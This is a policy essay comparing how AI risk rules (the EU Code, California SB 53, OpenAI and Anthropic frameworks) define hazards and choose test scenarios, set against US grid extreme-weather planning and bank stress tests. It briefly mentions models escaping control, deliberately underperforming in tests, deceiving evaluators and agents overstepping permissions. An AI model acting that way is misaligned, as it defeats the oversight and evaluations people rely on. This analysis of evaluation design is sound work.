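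The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. These routes resemble three of Europe's four named risks, so the law is less open than its thresholds for deaths and damage might suggest.

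New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also defines catastrophic outcomes and lets the developer choose the tests.

When the law defines the outcome, developers can improve their tests without waiting for the law to change. But no evaluation can directly measure the risk of 50 deaths. A developer can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, and must then argue how much those answers would help a real attacker. Two developers with identical test results could reach different conclusions, and the law provides no common scenario for resolving the difference.

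Because the threshold applies to a single incident, it excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model enabled a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The European procedure could include such a risk under economic security if the developer judged it specific to advanced models.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying an advanced model. This would address the problem of companies choosing their own tests, but officials would still have to choose the scenarios.

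### How companies sort the same risks

Developers had their own lists before the European Code existed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided severe risks into two groups. The tracked group covered biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with capability thresholds that triggered stronger safeguards. The second group, called research categories, covered possible dangers that did not yet qualify for tracking, such as long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and nuclear and radiological risks.

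To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable and severe. It also had to go beyond what was possible without the model and cause harm that was either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk in the research group could therefore become tracked if new evidence made it more plausible or researchers found a way to measure it.

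These criteria require a risk to be measurable. Engineers need something to measure before they can set a threshold, but a hazard may be poorly measured because it is new, which doesn't make it less dangerous. A company following these criteria could therefore give its strongest protections to the hazards it understands best.

A company can also stop tracking a risk. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. The 2025 version removed it and left political manipulation to the company's usage policies and misuse investigations. Three months later, the European Code named harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must always assess, so OpenAI could not rely on its own classification under the Code.

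Anthropic divided risks in a similar way in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. That version set formal thresholds for weapons and for AI's ability to do AI research, and treated cyberattacks as a subject for further investigation. Both companies could revise their lists on their own authority. A mandatory list is harder to change, which prevents a company from dropping a risk that has become inconvenient but also makes it slower to add new risks.

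The following table shows where these lists differ:

| Hazard | EU Code | California SB 53 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Covered | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Covered | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Covered if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Tracked |
| Loss of control | Named | Covered | Self-improvement tracked, several other aspects in research categories |
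| Manipulation of large populations | Named | Not listed | Handled outside the framework |
| Harm to public mental health | Example to consider | Not listed | Not listed |

### Whether the open procedure has added anything

Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes its search for further risks and the risks it found. The report includes the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. The summary describes the results in general terms and does not have to list the candidate risks that the signatory considered and rejected.

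Companies do test for hazards outside the four. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. This is weak evidence that the Code's procedure works, because a company can test for a hazard without classifying it as a systemic risk and need not explain why it chose a test in its system card (the report it publishes with a new model). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a test exists because of the Code, public criticism or the company's own research.

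Legislators acted directly in at least one case. The Code mentions child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as examples for developers to consider. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that generate such material began to apply, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Developers therefore no longer have the final say on whether this harm is serious enough to address, although the ban did not add a fifth named risk to the Code.

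### Short lists and open duties

The best argument for a short fixed list is that developers may otherwise skip even obvious hazards. CSET cited a review that found that fewer than half of the companies it covered reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Developers cannot ignore a risk that the rules name. Naming risks also makes comparison easier, although the Code would need common scenarios to gain most of that benefit.

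Each added risk also means more work, because it requires its own scenarios, tests, estimates and acceptance criteria, and the AI Office has to review the results. As on the grid, a fixed list is easier to enforce. It also gives developers more legal certainty, which they have good reason to want when fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover.

However, a short list directs money and expertise towards the hazards its drafters had in mind. All four European risks concern extreme misuse, mass influence or a model beyond human control. A developer could assess them carefully and still release a product that harms many of its users in more ordinary ways. A list of outcomes such as California's has a similar weakness, because it leaves out damage that never reaches the threshold in a single incident.

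Combining named risks with an open duty is therefore better than either alone, but developers can satisfy the European version of the open duty with little effort. The AI Office could strengthen it by asking developers to publish the names of all the risks they considered, with a sentence explaining each rejection. This would take little work and need not reveal anything useful to an attacker. If four developers listed emotional dependence as a systemic risk and a fifth rejected it, the AI Office would know which company to question. A risk that most developers had identified on their own would also be a good candidate for the next version of the fixed list.

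## Common scenarios or scenarios fitted to each footprint

A regulator can give every organisation the same scenario or fit the scenarios to each one's footprint. Each signatory of the European Code writes its own scenarios, so its tests can match how people use its model, but the results are hard to compare across signatories. American grid planners had to make a similar choice over heat waves.

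### One heat wave for neighbours, but not for the nation

The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, argued for fitting scenarios to each footprint. In its comments to FERC, it noted that hurricanes and floods often strike without extreme heat or cold. It wanted the new standard to base scenarios on the threats identified in each planning area's local footprint, whether they occurred together or separately. A utility on the Gulf Coast would then study hurricanes, but one in the Nevada desert would not.

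Others wanted planners to control the heat and cold events as well. American Electric Power proposed that each planning coordinator, an organisation that oversees grid planning for an area, develop events for its own territory. New York's grid operator and a group of transmission owners in the central United States also wanted planners to have latitude.

FERC refused, and ruled out any definition that left planners significant discretion over the weather conditions. Most spells of extreme heat and cold extend beyond any one planner's footprint, so neighbouring planners must assume similar weather for their plans to be compatible. The United States had 66 planning coordinators at the time, some of them small cities and counties, and one heat wave could easily cover several of their footprints.

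FERC also rejected a single event for the whole country, because regions differ in their weather and in how it affects them. For example, a 40 °C day is ordinary summer weather in Phoenix but an emergency in Seattle.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the institute was mainly concerned with which hazards an area should study, while FERC was deciding who should study the same version of a hazard. A regulator could let a coastal area add hurricanes and still require it to study the same heat wave as its neighbours.

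### How two local tests can both miss a shortage

Suppose two neighbouring areas, A and B, can each supply 50 units of electricity. On A's hottest day, A needs 52 units, but B is cooler and needs only 47, so B can send A 2 of its 3 spare units. On B's hottest day, the reverse happens. But a heat wave that covers both areas at once could leave both short, with neither able to help the other.

| Day | A needs | B needs | Total need | Total supply | Result |
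|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own worst day | 52 | 47 | 99 | 100 | 1 to spare |
| B's own worst day | 47 | 52 | 99 | 100 | 1 to spare |
| Shared heat wave | 52 | 52 | 104 | 100 | 4 short |

If A's planners test only A's worst day and B's planners test only B's, both areas pass. Each area's demand is 52 units both in its own test and in the shared heat wave, so the planners have judged their own demand correctly but misjudged how much the neighbouring area can send.

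Exchanging results afterwards might not reveal the problem. NERC's *Summary Response to TPL-008-1 Draft 3 Comments Received* (2024) records a proposal from SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, that each coordinator study its own footprint and share the results with its neighbours. Under that arrangement, A and B would each learn that the other had passed with the help of imports. They would discover the shortage only if someone examined what happens when both are hot on the same day, as a common event requires.

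### How far the event should extend

Planners who share an event need to know how large an area it covers. Respondents to FERC disagreed about whether to draw the boundary by geography, which groups places likely to face the same weather, or by electrical connections, which group parts of the grid that depend on one another.

American Electric Power, the power supplier Tri-State and the central transmission owners preferred a geographic boundary. The transmission owners argued that the risks of extreme temperatures and the right responses vary from place to place. Idaho Power preferred an electrical boundary because it would better capture how systems depend on each other.

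Either boundary can mislead planners who use it alone. Suppose the line between A and B can carry only 1 unit. On A's own worst day, it would be 1 unit short even though B had 3 to spare, and a study that only added up supply and demand across the hot area would miss the shortage. An electrical boundary might include a distant area that has strong lines to A but never shares its weather.

The Texas utility LCRA, the grid operator PJM and the Electric Power Research Institute wanted to use both geographic and electrical definitions. The institute said geographic definitions would help planners work out the conditions at the start of a study, while electrical ones would help them represent sudden equipment failures, which unfold much faster than a heat wave.

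Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, warned that if planners had to make their events overlap between regions, they could end up modelling extreme heat or cold over a much larger area than such weather is likely to cover.

The example shows how that could lead to a bad decision. Suppose there is also a third area, C, which lies outside the heat wave and has 6 units to spare. A line carrying 4 units from C would end the shortage in A and B. But if the required event also covers C, the model no longer includes C's spare power, so the line looks worthless. The planners might then build power stations or plan to cut off customers when a line would have been enough.

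FERC told NERC to choose between the two kinds of boundary and to describe clearly how planners should define the area.

### The zones in TPL-008-1

In a March 2024 account of its work, NERC said that the selected benchmark weather event would determine the affected area, though this was only its initial plan. This would have matched each study closely to its event, but planners might have needed new partners whenever they chose a different event.

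The final standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, instead divides the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico into 20 fixed zones. NERC describes the zones as a balance between the geographic and electrical approaches. Each zone covers places likely to experience similar weather, but the borders also depend on where separate grids meet and which operators balance supply and demand.

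Under requirement R2, all the planning coordinators in a zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event, then work together to build common planning cases from them. NERC suggested that a majority could settle any disagreement, leaving the dissenting coordinator to justify its position to auditors.

For equipment failures, the standard gives every planner the same categories, such as the loss of one generator, line or transformer, or of two lines that share towers. But under requirement R7, each planner picks the failures in each category that it expects to do the most damage to its own part of the grid, and keeps a written explanation of its choice. Areas A and B would both have to model the shared heat wave, but A could test the loss of its largest power station while B tested the loss of a vulnerable line.

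FERC had asked for a common set of failures for every planner to study. NERC instead supplied common categories of failure, which is looser but sensible, because planners do not share the same transformers and power lines. Planners do need to study the same weather, because it hits neighbouring areas at the same time, but the weakest piece of equipment usually differs from one area to the next.

Many respondents to the third draft told NERC that some zones were far too large, especially those of SPP and MISO, whose territories stretch from the northern plains to Texas. They complained that the events identified for such varied territory were not really extreme.

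Averaging can produce this effect. Suppose that on one day the north of a zone reaches 30 °C and the south 42 °C, while on another both reach 37 °C. Weighted equally, the two halves average 36 °C on the first day and 37 °C on the second. A rule based on the average would rank the second day as more extreme, although the south is 5 °C cooler than on the first day. Averaging over an oversized zone can therefore make the event too mild, whereas Entergy had feared that an oversized event would be too severe.

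NERC responded by splitting SPP and MISO into northern and southern zones and separating Ontario from Canada's Maritime provinces. Respondents had explained that Ontario and the Maritimes experience extreme temperatures at different times and can exchange very little power, so neither geography nor electrical connections justified studying them together.

However, smaller zones bring back the original problem at their borders. If A and B belonged to different zones, the standard would not require them to model the heat wave that covers both. Planners only have to adjust their assumptions about conditions outside their zone "as needed". They may, but need not, use the same event as another zone in the same broader planning region, if it is extreme enough for both. NERC told one respondent that the standard was a minimum and that coordinators were welcome to work across zones.

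This leaves a gap, because FERC had proposed that studies consider whether bad weather in neighbouring areas would limit an area's imports. NERC could close much of the gap by requiring one extra case for each pair of neighbouring zones that expect to rely on each other's power in extreme weather. Most of the 190 possible pairs would not need one, because they are far apart or exchange little electricity.

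### A common recession with additions for some banks

American bank supervisors start with one scenario for every bank and add to it according to each bank's business. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), 32 banks face the same severe recession. Eight of them, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, also face a sudden shock to financial markets and the failure of their largest counterparty (a firm on the other side of their trades). Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which hold securities for investors, face the counterparty failure but not the market shock to their own trading positions. The other 22 face only the recession.

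A bank must take the market shock if its trading assets and liabilities total at least $50 billion, or at least 10 per cent of its total assets, unless it belongs to the regulator's category for less complex large banks. Every bank that takes the shock faces the same one.

The counterparty component uses a common rule to produce a different scenario for each bank. The bank revalues certain trades and securities loans under the market shock, works out which counterparty's failure would then cost it the most, and counts that loss. The rule excludes some counterparties, such as the American government and highly rated foreign governments. Two banks may therefore test the failure of different firms, but a bank that does the calculation honestly can't choose a firm whose failure would cost it little. Grid planners have more freedom under R7, because they judge for themselves which equipment failures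 would be worst.

A common scenario is harder on some banks than on others. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a fall in long-term interest rates may help one bank and hurt another, depending on what each holds. The additions do not fully correct for this. In the 2026 test, interest rates fall in the recession but rise sharply in the market shock, so the 22 banks that face only the recession are not tested against rising rates. Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness was its long-dated bonds, and a similar bank with little trading business could be among the 22.

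The threshold for the market shock is based on how much a bank trades, but a bank can be badly exposed to interest rates without trading much. The Federal Reserve has the power to add components for a particular bank because of its activities or risk profile. It could use that power to test rising rates at banks with large bond holdings, or set a second threshold for them.

### Driverless vehicles and the conditions they are built for

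European approval rules for driverless vehicles depend more directly on the footprint. An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2023) gives a format for describing these conditions, which include fixed features, such as road type and junctions, and changing ones, such as weather, light and traffic.

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 sets the parameters for the traffic scenarios relevant to an automated driving system. It also gives authorities criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. For example, the makers of a shuttle that runs only inside a business park by day need to show that it can stop for someone who steps out from behind a parked van, but they don't need to test it on a motorway at night. The European Commission's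 (2026) amendment to the regulation likewise defines automated valet parking as a feature that works within an operational design domain.

The domain has to be precise to be useful. *Operating scenarios for testing Automated Driving Systems in challenging conditions* (Bolovinou, Anagnostopoulou et al., 2022) observes that engineers planning prototype tests usually describe the scenarios in abstract language. If the domain includes "light rain", two engineers could test the same vehicle in quite different weather. The ISO format is meant to make such descriptions consistent and readable by people and computers.

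Fitting tests to the domain gives manufacturers a reason to define it narrowly, since a smaller domain means fewer scenarios. This does no harm as long as the vehicle stays inside the domain. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use, which can help authorities check whether road conditions match those in the application.

### The footprint of an AI model

A regulator could describe an AI model's footprint by its tools, permissions, languages, and users, and by the products that companies build on it. The same model might help a child with homework in Finnish and edit a database of customer accounts on another company's computers. A test designed for homework help reveals little about how the model would handle the database.

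The comparison with driverless vehicles has limits, because a developer has less control over where its model is used. Other companies connect the model to tools that the developer has never seen. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. A narrow footprint should therefore excuse a developer from tests only if the developer can enforce it, for instance by blocking access to payment systems, and not if it is merely stated in the terms of use.

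Some tests still need to be the same for every model. If the concern is that criminals could use a model to break into computers, its intended use hardly matters, because criminals will ignore it. They can also choose between models, so a regulator needs to know which one would help them most. Results are comparable only if every model gets the same tasks, prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and is scored the same way.

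Tests of whether an agent oversteps its instructions have to vary more, because its permissions determine what counts as overstepping. An agent that a user has asked to clear out old files may delete one without doing anything wrong. If the user asked only for a summary of the file, deleting it would be a serious breach. A regulator could still use a common version of this test for comparison, alongside versions fitted to each product:

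| Part of the footprint | Common test | Fitted test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The same set for every model | The tools that a product actually provides |
| Permissions | The same accounts, with the same ones off limits | The access that customers usually grant |
| Languages | An agreed set, with checked translations | Any other language with many users |
| Users | The same scripted requests | Requests typical of the product's users, including children if it admits them |
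| Products | The model with a standard set of instructions | The finished product, with its own instructions and filters |

Even when all models must take the same test, the same tools may not suit them all. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 hacking tasks. With shared tools, model X completes 40 and model Y completes 50. With the tools that suit each model best, X completes 70 and Y completes 55. Y looks more dangerous with the shared tools, but a skilled attacker would prefer X. A regulator needs the first pair of scores to compare the models under equal conditions, and the second to judge how much harm each could do.

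The number of fitted tests quickly becomes too large to require them all. Five sets of tools, four levels of permission, ten languages and three groups of users make 600 combinations for a single product. The grid and banking rules suggest two ways to choose among them. Developers could pick the combinations they expect to be most dangerous and explain their choice in writing, as under R7. Or a formula could determine the choice, as with the banks' counterparties. It might require a test of the product with the broadest permissions among those with more than a million users.

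The formula gives developers less room to choose an easy test, which matters given how mild banks' own scenarios were before the financial crisis. But it can miss a small product with unusually dangerous access, such as one that controls laboratory equipment. A regulator could require two combinations, one chosen by formula and one by the developer, without adding much work.

Some common scenarios are necessary because failures can happen at the same time, as in a shared heat wave. A hospital might book appointments through one AI service and keep a second as a backup, with both running on the same model. If the developer has to withdraw that model, both services stop at once. Each supplier could truthfully report that the hospital would cope with the failure of its own service. Both suppliers would have to test the loss of the shared model to find the weakness.

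### What the European Code requires about context

The European Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers models, not the complete systems that companies build with them. But its signatories accept that their assessments should consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it in use, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The Code is more specific about how to run the tests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluators must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do and guard against the model deceiving them. Their methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the developer expects people to use it. For example, they can improve the prompts or give the model more computing time, better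 tools or further training.

These duties should make tests more realistic but not more comparable, because developers expect different uses. The Code also doesn't fully cover uses that are possible but unexpected. The duty to match likely misusers helps to cover deliberate abuse, but not a well-meaning customer who connects a model to equipment its developer never considered.

Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score substantially. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' practices in 2025 includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests with results for five attempts, where one success is enough to pass. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Two honest reports could therefore give the same model scores of 20 and 67 per cent on the same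 task.

Ziosi and colleagues reported sensitivity to prompt wording, and David Slater's firm claimed gains from extra training. Both also suggest that the set-up matters. This evidence supports recording the tools, prompts and number of attempts with every score, but it does not measure how much a model's behaviour changes between languages, or between a test environment and a real product. That uncertainty is a good reason to run fitted tests, but not to assume that the results will differ greatly. A regulator could learn a good deal at modest cost by having developers repeat some of the common tests in several languages, with everything else unchanged and the translations checked by native speakers.

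## Choosing events from the historical record

Neighbouring planners who must study the same heat wave have to agree on which one. Temperature records go back decades, so planners can rank past spells of heat and cold and choose one near the top. NERC has ranked these events for the United States and much of Canada and keeps the results in a public library. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) describes the method in enough detail for readers to check it.

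### From hourly temperatures to a shortlist

The ranking uses hourly temperatures from 1 January 1980 to 31 December 2022. The American figures come from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, which used a computer model and a reconstruction of past weather to estimate temperatures in squares 12 kilometres across. These estimates may differ from what a local thermometer recorded. *NERC Project 2023-07 Project Update* (Mallory, 2024) explains that they were used because only 200 to 300 weather stations have long, consistent records, while the model covers every county in the same way. Telos Energy, the consultancy that did the ranking, had made only limited checks of the laboratory's data, although temperature is easier to model than wind or ice.

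The laboratory's data stop at the Canadian border, so Telos used weather stations for Canada. NERC lists just one for the whole of Ontario.

The next step was to produce a single temperature for each zone. The laboratory averaged the temperatures of the grid squares in each county, then weighted the counties by population to get a temperature for each of 54 balancing authorities (the organisations that keep supply and demand balanced minute to minute). Where a zone contained several authorities, Telos weighted them by their peak demand in 2022. If one authority with three-quarters of a zone's demand was at 30 °C and another with the remaining quarter was at 38 °C, the zone's temperature would be 32 °C. Telos began with 16 zones, some of which NERC later split to make the 20 in the final standard.

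For each day, Telos then averaged the zone's lowest temperature with the lows of the day before and the day after. It did the same with the daily highs. NERC assumed that a long spell strains the grid more than a single extreme day, because demand and power station failures build up. These invented lows show the effect:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell A | −6 °C | −19 °C | −5 °C | −10 °C |
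| Spell B | −12 °C | −14 °C | −13 °C | −13 °C |

Spell B ranks as more extreme, although spell A had the coldest night by 5 °C. This ranking is reasonable if the main worry is several days of heavy demand. It would be a mistake if many of the zone's power stations stop working at −17 °C, because only spell A would reveal the problem.

Telos took the 40 hottest and 40 coldest three-day averages in each zone. Because one long cold spell can fill several places in such a ranking, Telos kept only the more extreme of any two entries within a week of each other.

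It put a one-week window around each remaining date and grouped the dates whose windows overlapped, to find events that several zones shared. An event went on the shortlist if it ranked first or second in any zone, or if at least three zones had it among their five worst at the same time. The version Mallory presented in September 2024 contained 17 cold events and 27 hot ones. NERC says there are fewer cold events because extreme cold tends to cover large areas at once, while heat is often more local.

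### The recommended events

From the shortlist, NERC recommended one cold event and one heat event for each of three broad regions:

| Region | Cold | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Western United States and western Canada | 17 December 1990 to 2 January 1991 | 13 to 26 July 2006 |
| Central and south-eastern United States and central Canada | 19 to 27 December 1989 | 21 June to 9 July 2012 |
| North-eastern United States and eastern Canada | 13 to 29 January 1994 | 16 to 25 July 2011, printed as 2021 |

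The year NERC gives for the north-eastern heat wave, 2021, is almost certainly a misprint. It appears in both the final document and NERC's *DRAFT ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024), which NERC issued two months earlier. But the rankings in Mallory's presentation include an event from 16 to 25 July 2011 and none on those dates in 2021. A planner who used the printed dates would study a period that the rankings don't list as extreme.

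The list also omits the cold wave of December 1983, which NERC calls the most extreme cold event. It covered the whole mainland United States and was among the ten coldest events in ten zones. NERC preferred regional events, some of which were worse locally. For example, the cold of December 1990 ranks as the coldest in five western zones.

Zones that share an event may not have had their worst weather on the same day. In January 1994 New England was coldest on the 16th and New York on the 20th. In the summer of 2012 the heat peaked in Texas on 26 June and in the Midwest on 5 July. The grouping method allows this because a chain of overlapping windows can link dates more than a week apart. If New York's planners model only 20 January, they may find that New England has spare power, but modeling only the 16th would miss New York's own peak. For this reason, NERC advises planners to assess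 several points in time, but requirement R2 obliges them only to agree on an event.

### Why recent blackouts are missing

NERC's three cold events date from 1989 to 1994 and its western heat wave from 2006, so all four predate the blackouts since 2011 that FERC cited in its order.

For Texas, NERC recommended the cold of December 1989 over that of February 2021. During the 2021 freeze, according to a presentation by FERC staff, power stations in ERCOT's area had an average of 34,000 megawatts out of service for more than two days. That was nearly half of the area's record winter demand. Operators in the affected regions cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate cut in American history.

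Even so, December 1989 ranks first for cold in Texas and February 2021 second. Other reviews broadly agree. IHS Markit's *ERCOT power crisis* ranks the 2021 freeze behind those of 1949 and 1989 in severity and estimates that a similar one occurs every 14 to 35 years. *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap* (Doss-Gollin, 2021) also finds several precedents. But the order can vary by city. In ERCOT's *Texas Climate 101 Winter Temp Extremes* (2021), the coldest reading in Dallas is about half a degree Celsius lower for 2021 than for 1989.

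NERC's choice for Texas is therefore defensible as a judgement about temperature. But February 2021 has an advantage as a planning case that the ranking does not reflect, because planners know how a recent version of the grid behaved, including which stations froze, when gas ran short and how far demand rose. To use 1989, they have to assume how equipment that mostly did not exist then would perform in that year's weather. If those assumptions are optimistic, 1989 could be the easier test even though it was colder.

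The choice for the Pacific Northwest is harder to defend. The heat wave of June 2021 ranks first there and in western Canada, but NERC recommended July 2006, which ranks only sixth in the Pacific Northwest. The reason is probably that the 2006 heat covered more of the West:

| Event | Ranks in the zones affected |
|---|---|
| July 2006 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 and 9 |
| June 2021 | 1, 1, 16 and 21 |

The July 2006 heat wave is a good test of whether western zones could help one another, but it was milder in Oregon and Washington than one those states have already experienced. R2 requires a common event only within each zone, so planners need not make this compromise.

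Planners can still choose the 2021 events, and NERC tells them to search the whole list for the events that would be worst for their own area and its neighbours. NERC could have recommended two events wherever the most widespread spell was not the most severe. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for TPL-008-1* (2024), planners may study more than one set of events, but the minimum is one set every five years, so most will have little reason to pay for a second.

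### What temperature alone leaves out

NERC acknowledges that its ranking leaves out drought, weak wind and sun, wildfires and hurricanes. It also leaves out humidity, which makes people use more air conditioning at the same temperature. On a grid that depends on wind farms, a mild cold spell with no wind could cause a larger power shortage than a colder, windier spell. In Mallory's presentation, Telos warned that the hottest and coldest events are not necessarily the hardest for a current or future power system.

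Research by NERC staff suggests that equipment failures follow temperature only loosely. In *Power system resilience against extreme temperatures*, Ekisheva, Claypool and colleagues studied nine years of hourly records for lines and power stations within 50 miles of a Midwestern airport. The day's lowest temperature explained only 7.4 per cent of the variation in how much generating capacity was out of service. A low figure is unsurprising, because most hours in any year are mild and machines also break down for other reasons. Still, significantly more capacity was unavailable on days with lows below about −13 °C.

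Ekisheva and colleagues found almost ten times as many outages per hour during Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, as during other cold snaps. Yet Elliott is not on the September 2024 shortlist, and its coldest day ranks only twelfth in the south-eastern zone. The study covers a single place, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to rank events by the outages they caused as well as by temperature.

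Planners can correct for some of this. The library's hourly files for the 15 American zones include humidity, sunlight and wind speed on the 40 most extreme days, according to NERC. The five Canadian zones have no such files. Texas RE's *Cold Weather Risk* (2026) cites a state weather report that also covers wind, snow and rain and goes back to 1899. But these data only help planners describe events already on the list, and a windless week with ordinary temperatures would never get into the library.

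### How extreme is one of the 20 worst?

FERC noted that planners may develop their own events instead of using NERC's, subject to NERC's approval. Any event they use must meet two criteria in NERC's standard. Under R2.1, planners must consider at least 40 years of temperature data, ending no more than five years before they choose the event. Under R2.2, the event must represent one of the zone's 20 most extreme temperature conditions, measured by the three-day average.

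NERC requires 40 years of data because, according to its technical rationale, many of the worst events happened in the 1980s and 1990s. In early data for PJM's zone, the five worst cold spells all fell between 1983 and 1994. A planner who used only the past 25 years of data would have missed all five.

The rationale does not explain the number 20. The number emerged after industry voters rejected two drafts of the standard, each with about 18 per cent approval. They objected mainly to the benchmark events. Mallory presented the new criteria as giving planners more flexibility, and she asked her audience whether 20 was the right number.

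A return period is the average time between events at least as severe as a given one. If the 20 conditions are 20 separate events in 40 years, planners could choose one with a return period of two years (40 ÷ 20). FERC's example of a benchmark was an event expected once in 50 years. NERC assumes in its rationale that benchmark temperatures fall outside the range planners already study under the older standard, but weather that occurs every two years on average may well fall inside it.

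The criterion is stricter if the 20 conditions are days, as they seem to be in NERC's library. NERC describes the top 40 entries there as days, and the published lists count neighbouring days separately. In the south-eastern zone, Mallory's 20 coldest days belong to only nine cold spells, and the 20 hottest to five hot ones. August 2007 alone supplies 11 of the hot days. Over 43 years, the return periods of the mildest permitted spells are therefore:

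| South-eastern zone | Separate spells among the 20 days | Return period of the mildest |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 9 | 43 ÷ 9, or about 5 years |
| Heat | 5 | 43 ÷ 5, or about 9 years |

This is better than two years but still far short of 50. Severity also varies widely, at least for cold. The three-day average low in the south-east was −17.4 °C on the worst day and −10.1 °C on the twentieth-worst. Heat varies less, from 41.6 °C to 39.4 °C. A utility that expects an expensive corrective plan has a motive to argue for milder events, as bankers preferred mild recessions, and the rule allows this.

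NERC could close most of this gap by defining the criterion in terms of separate spells and reducing the number that qualify. Any of the three worst spells in 43 years would have a return period of at least 14 years. A 43-year record is too short to provide a reliable 50-year event, because even its worst spell has an estimated return period of only about 43 years.

### The chance of beating the record

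Suppose that planners choose the most severe event available. They may still face something worse, and a short calculation gives the odds.

Take the hottest three-day average in each of the past 43 years, and add the corresponding figures for the next 10. Assume that the climate is steady, that the years are independent and that no two figures tie. The highest of the 53 is then equally likely to fall in any year. The chance that it falls in one of the 10 future years is

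10 ÷ (43 + 10) = 10 ÷ 53, or about 19 per cent.

For a record of *n* years and a planning period of *k* years, the chance is *k* ÷ (*n* + *k*). It does not depend on the shape of the temperature distribution, which is useful because nobody knows exactly how rare the most extreme temperatures are.

If one zone has a 19 per cent chance of beating its heat record within 10 years, then among 20 zones with records of the same length, an average of 20 × 10 ÷ 53, or nearly four, would do so. Neighbouring zones tend to be hot in the same year, but this does not change the average.

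Warming raises the chance of a new heat record. For illustration, if each future year is twice as likely as each past year to be the hottest of all, the 10 future years count as 20, and the chance rises to 20 ÷ 63, or about 32 per cent. If each future year is only half as likely as a past one to be the coldest, the chance of a new cold record falls to 5 ÷ 48, or about 10 per cent. The true figures depend on how large the trend is compared with ordinary year-to-year variation, and this differs between zones.

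A longer record helps, within limits. The Texas report covers 123 years, so in a steady climate the chance of a new record in the next 10 years would be 10 ÷ 133, or about 8 per cent. But in a warming climate, summer temperatures from 1900 are little help in estimating the worst heat of the 2030s. Early data may still be useful for cold. The lowest temperature in ERCOT's list for Dallas, about −22 °C, dates from February 1899, and the NERC library omits it because it starts 81 years later.

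### Adding projections of future weather

NERC's ranking gives no extra weight to recent years and uses no projections. This fits poorly with FERC's finding, summarised in ScottMadden's *FERC Homes In on Transmission*, that planners cannot forecast future conditions simply by extending past weather patterns.

FERC has expected NERC to add projections since it approved the standard in 2025. The laboratory's dataset already contains projected hourly weather up to 2099 under eight climate scenarios, and Telos noted in Mallory's presentation that projections could be added. But NERC would still have to decide which scenario to use, or how to combine several, and planners could reasonably dispute that choice in a way they couldn't dispute that December 1989 happened. A modest approach would be to keep the historical event and raise its temperatures by the warming projected for the planning year,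 which would preserve the event's shape and timing.

Progress so far has been in the historical data. NERC's *TPL-008-1 Benchmark Temperature Events* (2025), the index to the library, provides daily temperatures and top-40 lists for all 20 zones, including those NERC created late in the drafting, but lists no projected events. The October 2024 draft of the process scheduled a review of the selection criteria for 2026 and new events for 2027, as part of a five-year cycle.

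NERC can't delay the 2027 date by much, because the library's American data end in December 2022 and R2.1 requires data that end no more than five years before planners choose an event. Planners who choose in 2027 can use the present library, but those who wait until R2 takes effect on 1 April 2028 will need newer data. That update would be a good time for NERC to add projections too.

### What an AI regulator could rank

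An AI regulator could rank reports of incidents involving models in use, together with failures that testers found in earlier evaluations. It could sort them by hazard, as NERC sorted temperatures by zone, and merge reports that stem from the same flaw. It could then shortlist the two worst cases for each hazard, along with any failure that ranks among the five worst at three or more developers. The Pacific Northwest example shows why both criteria matter, because failures that many developers share make good common tests, but the most serious failure on record should be included even if only one developer has seen it.

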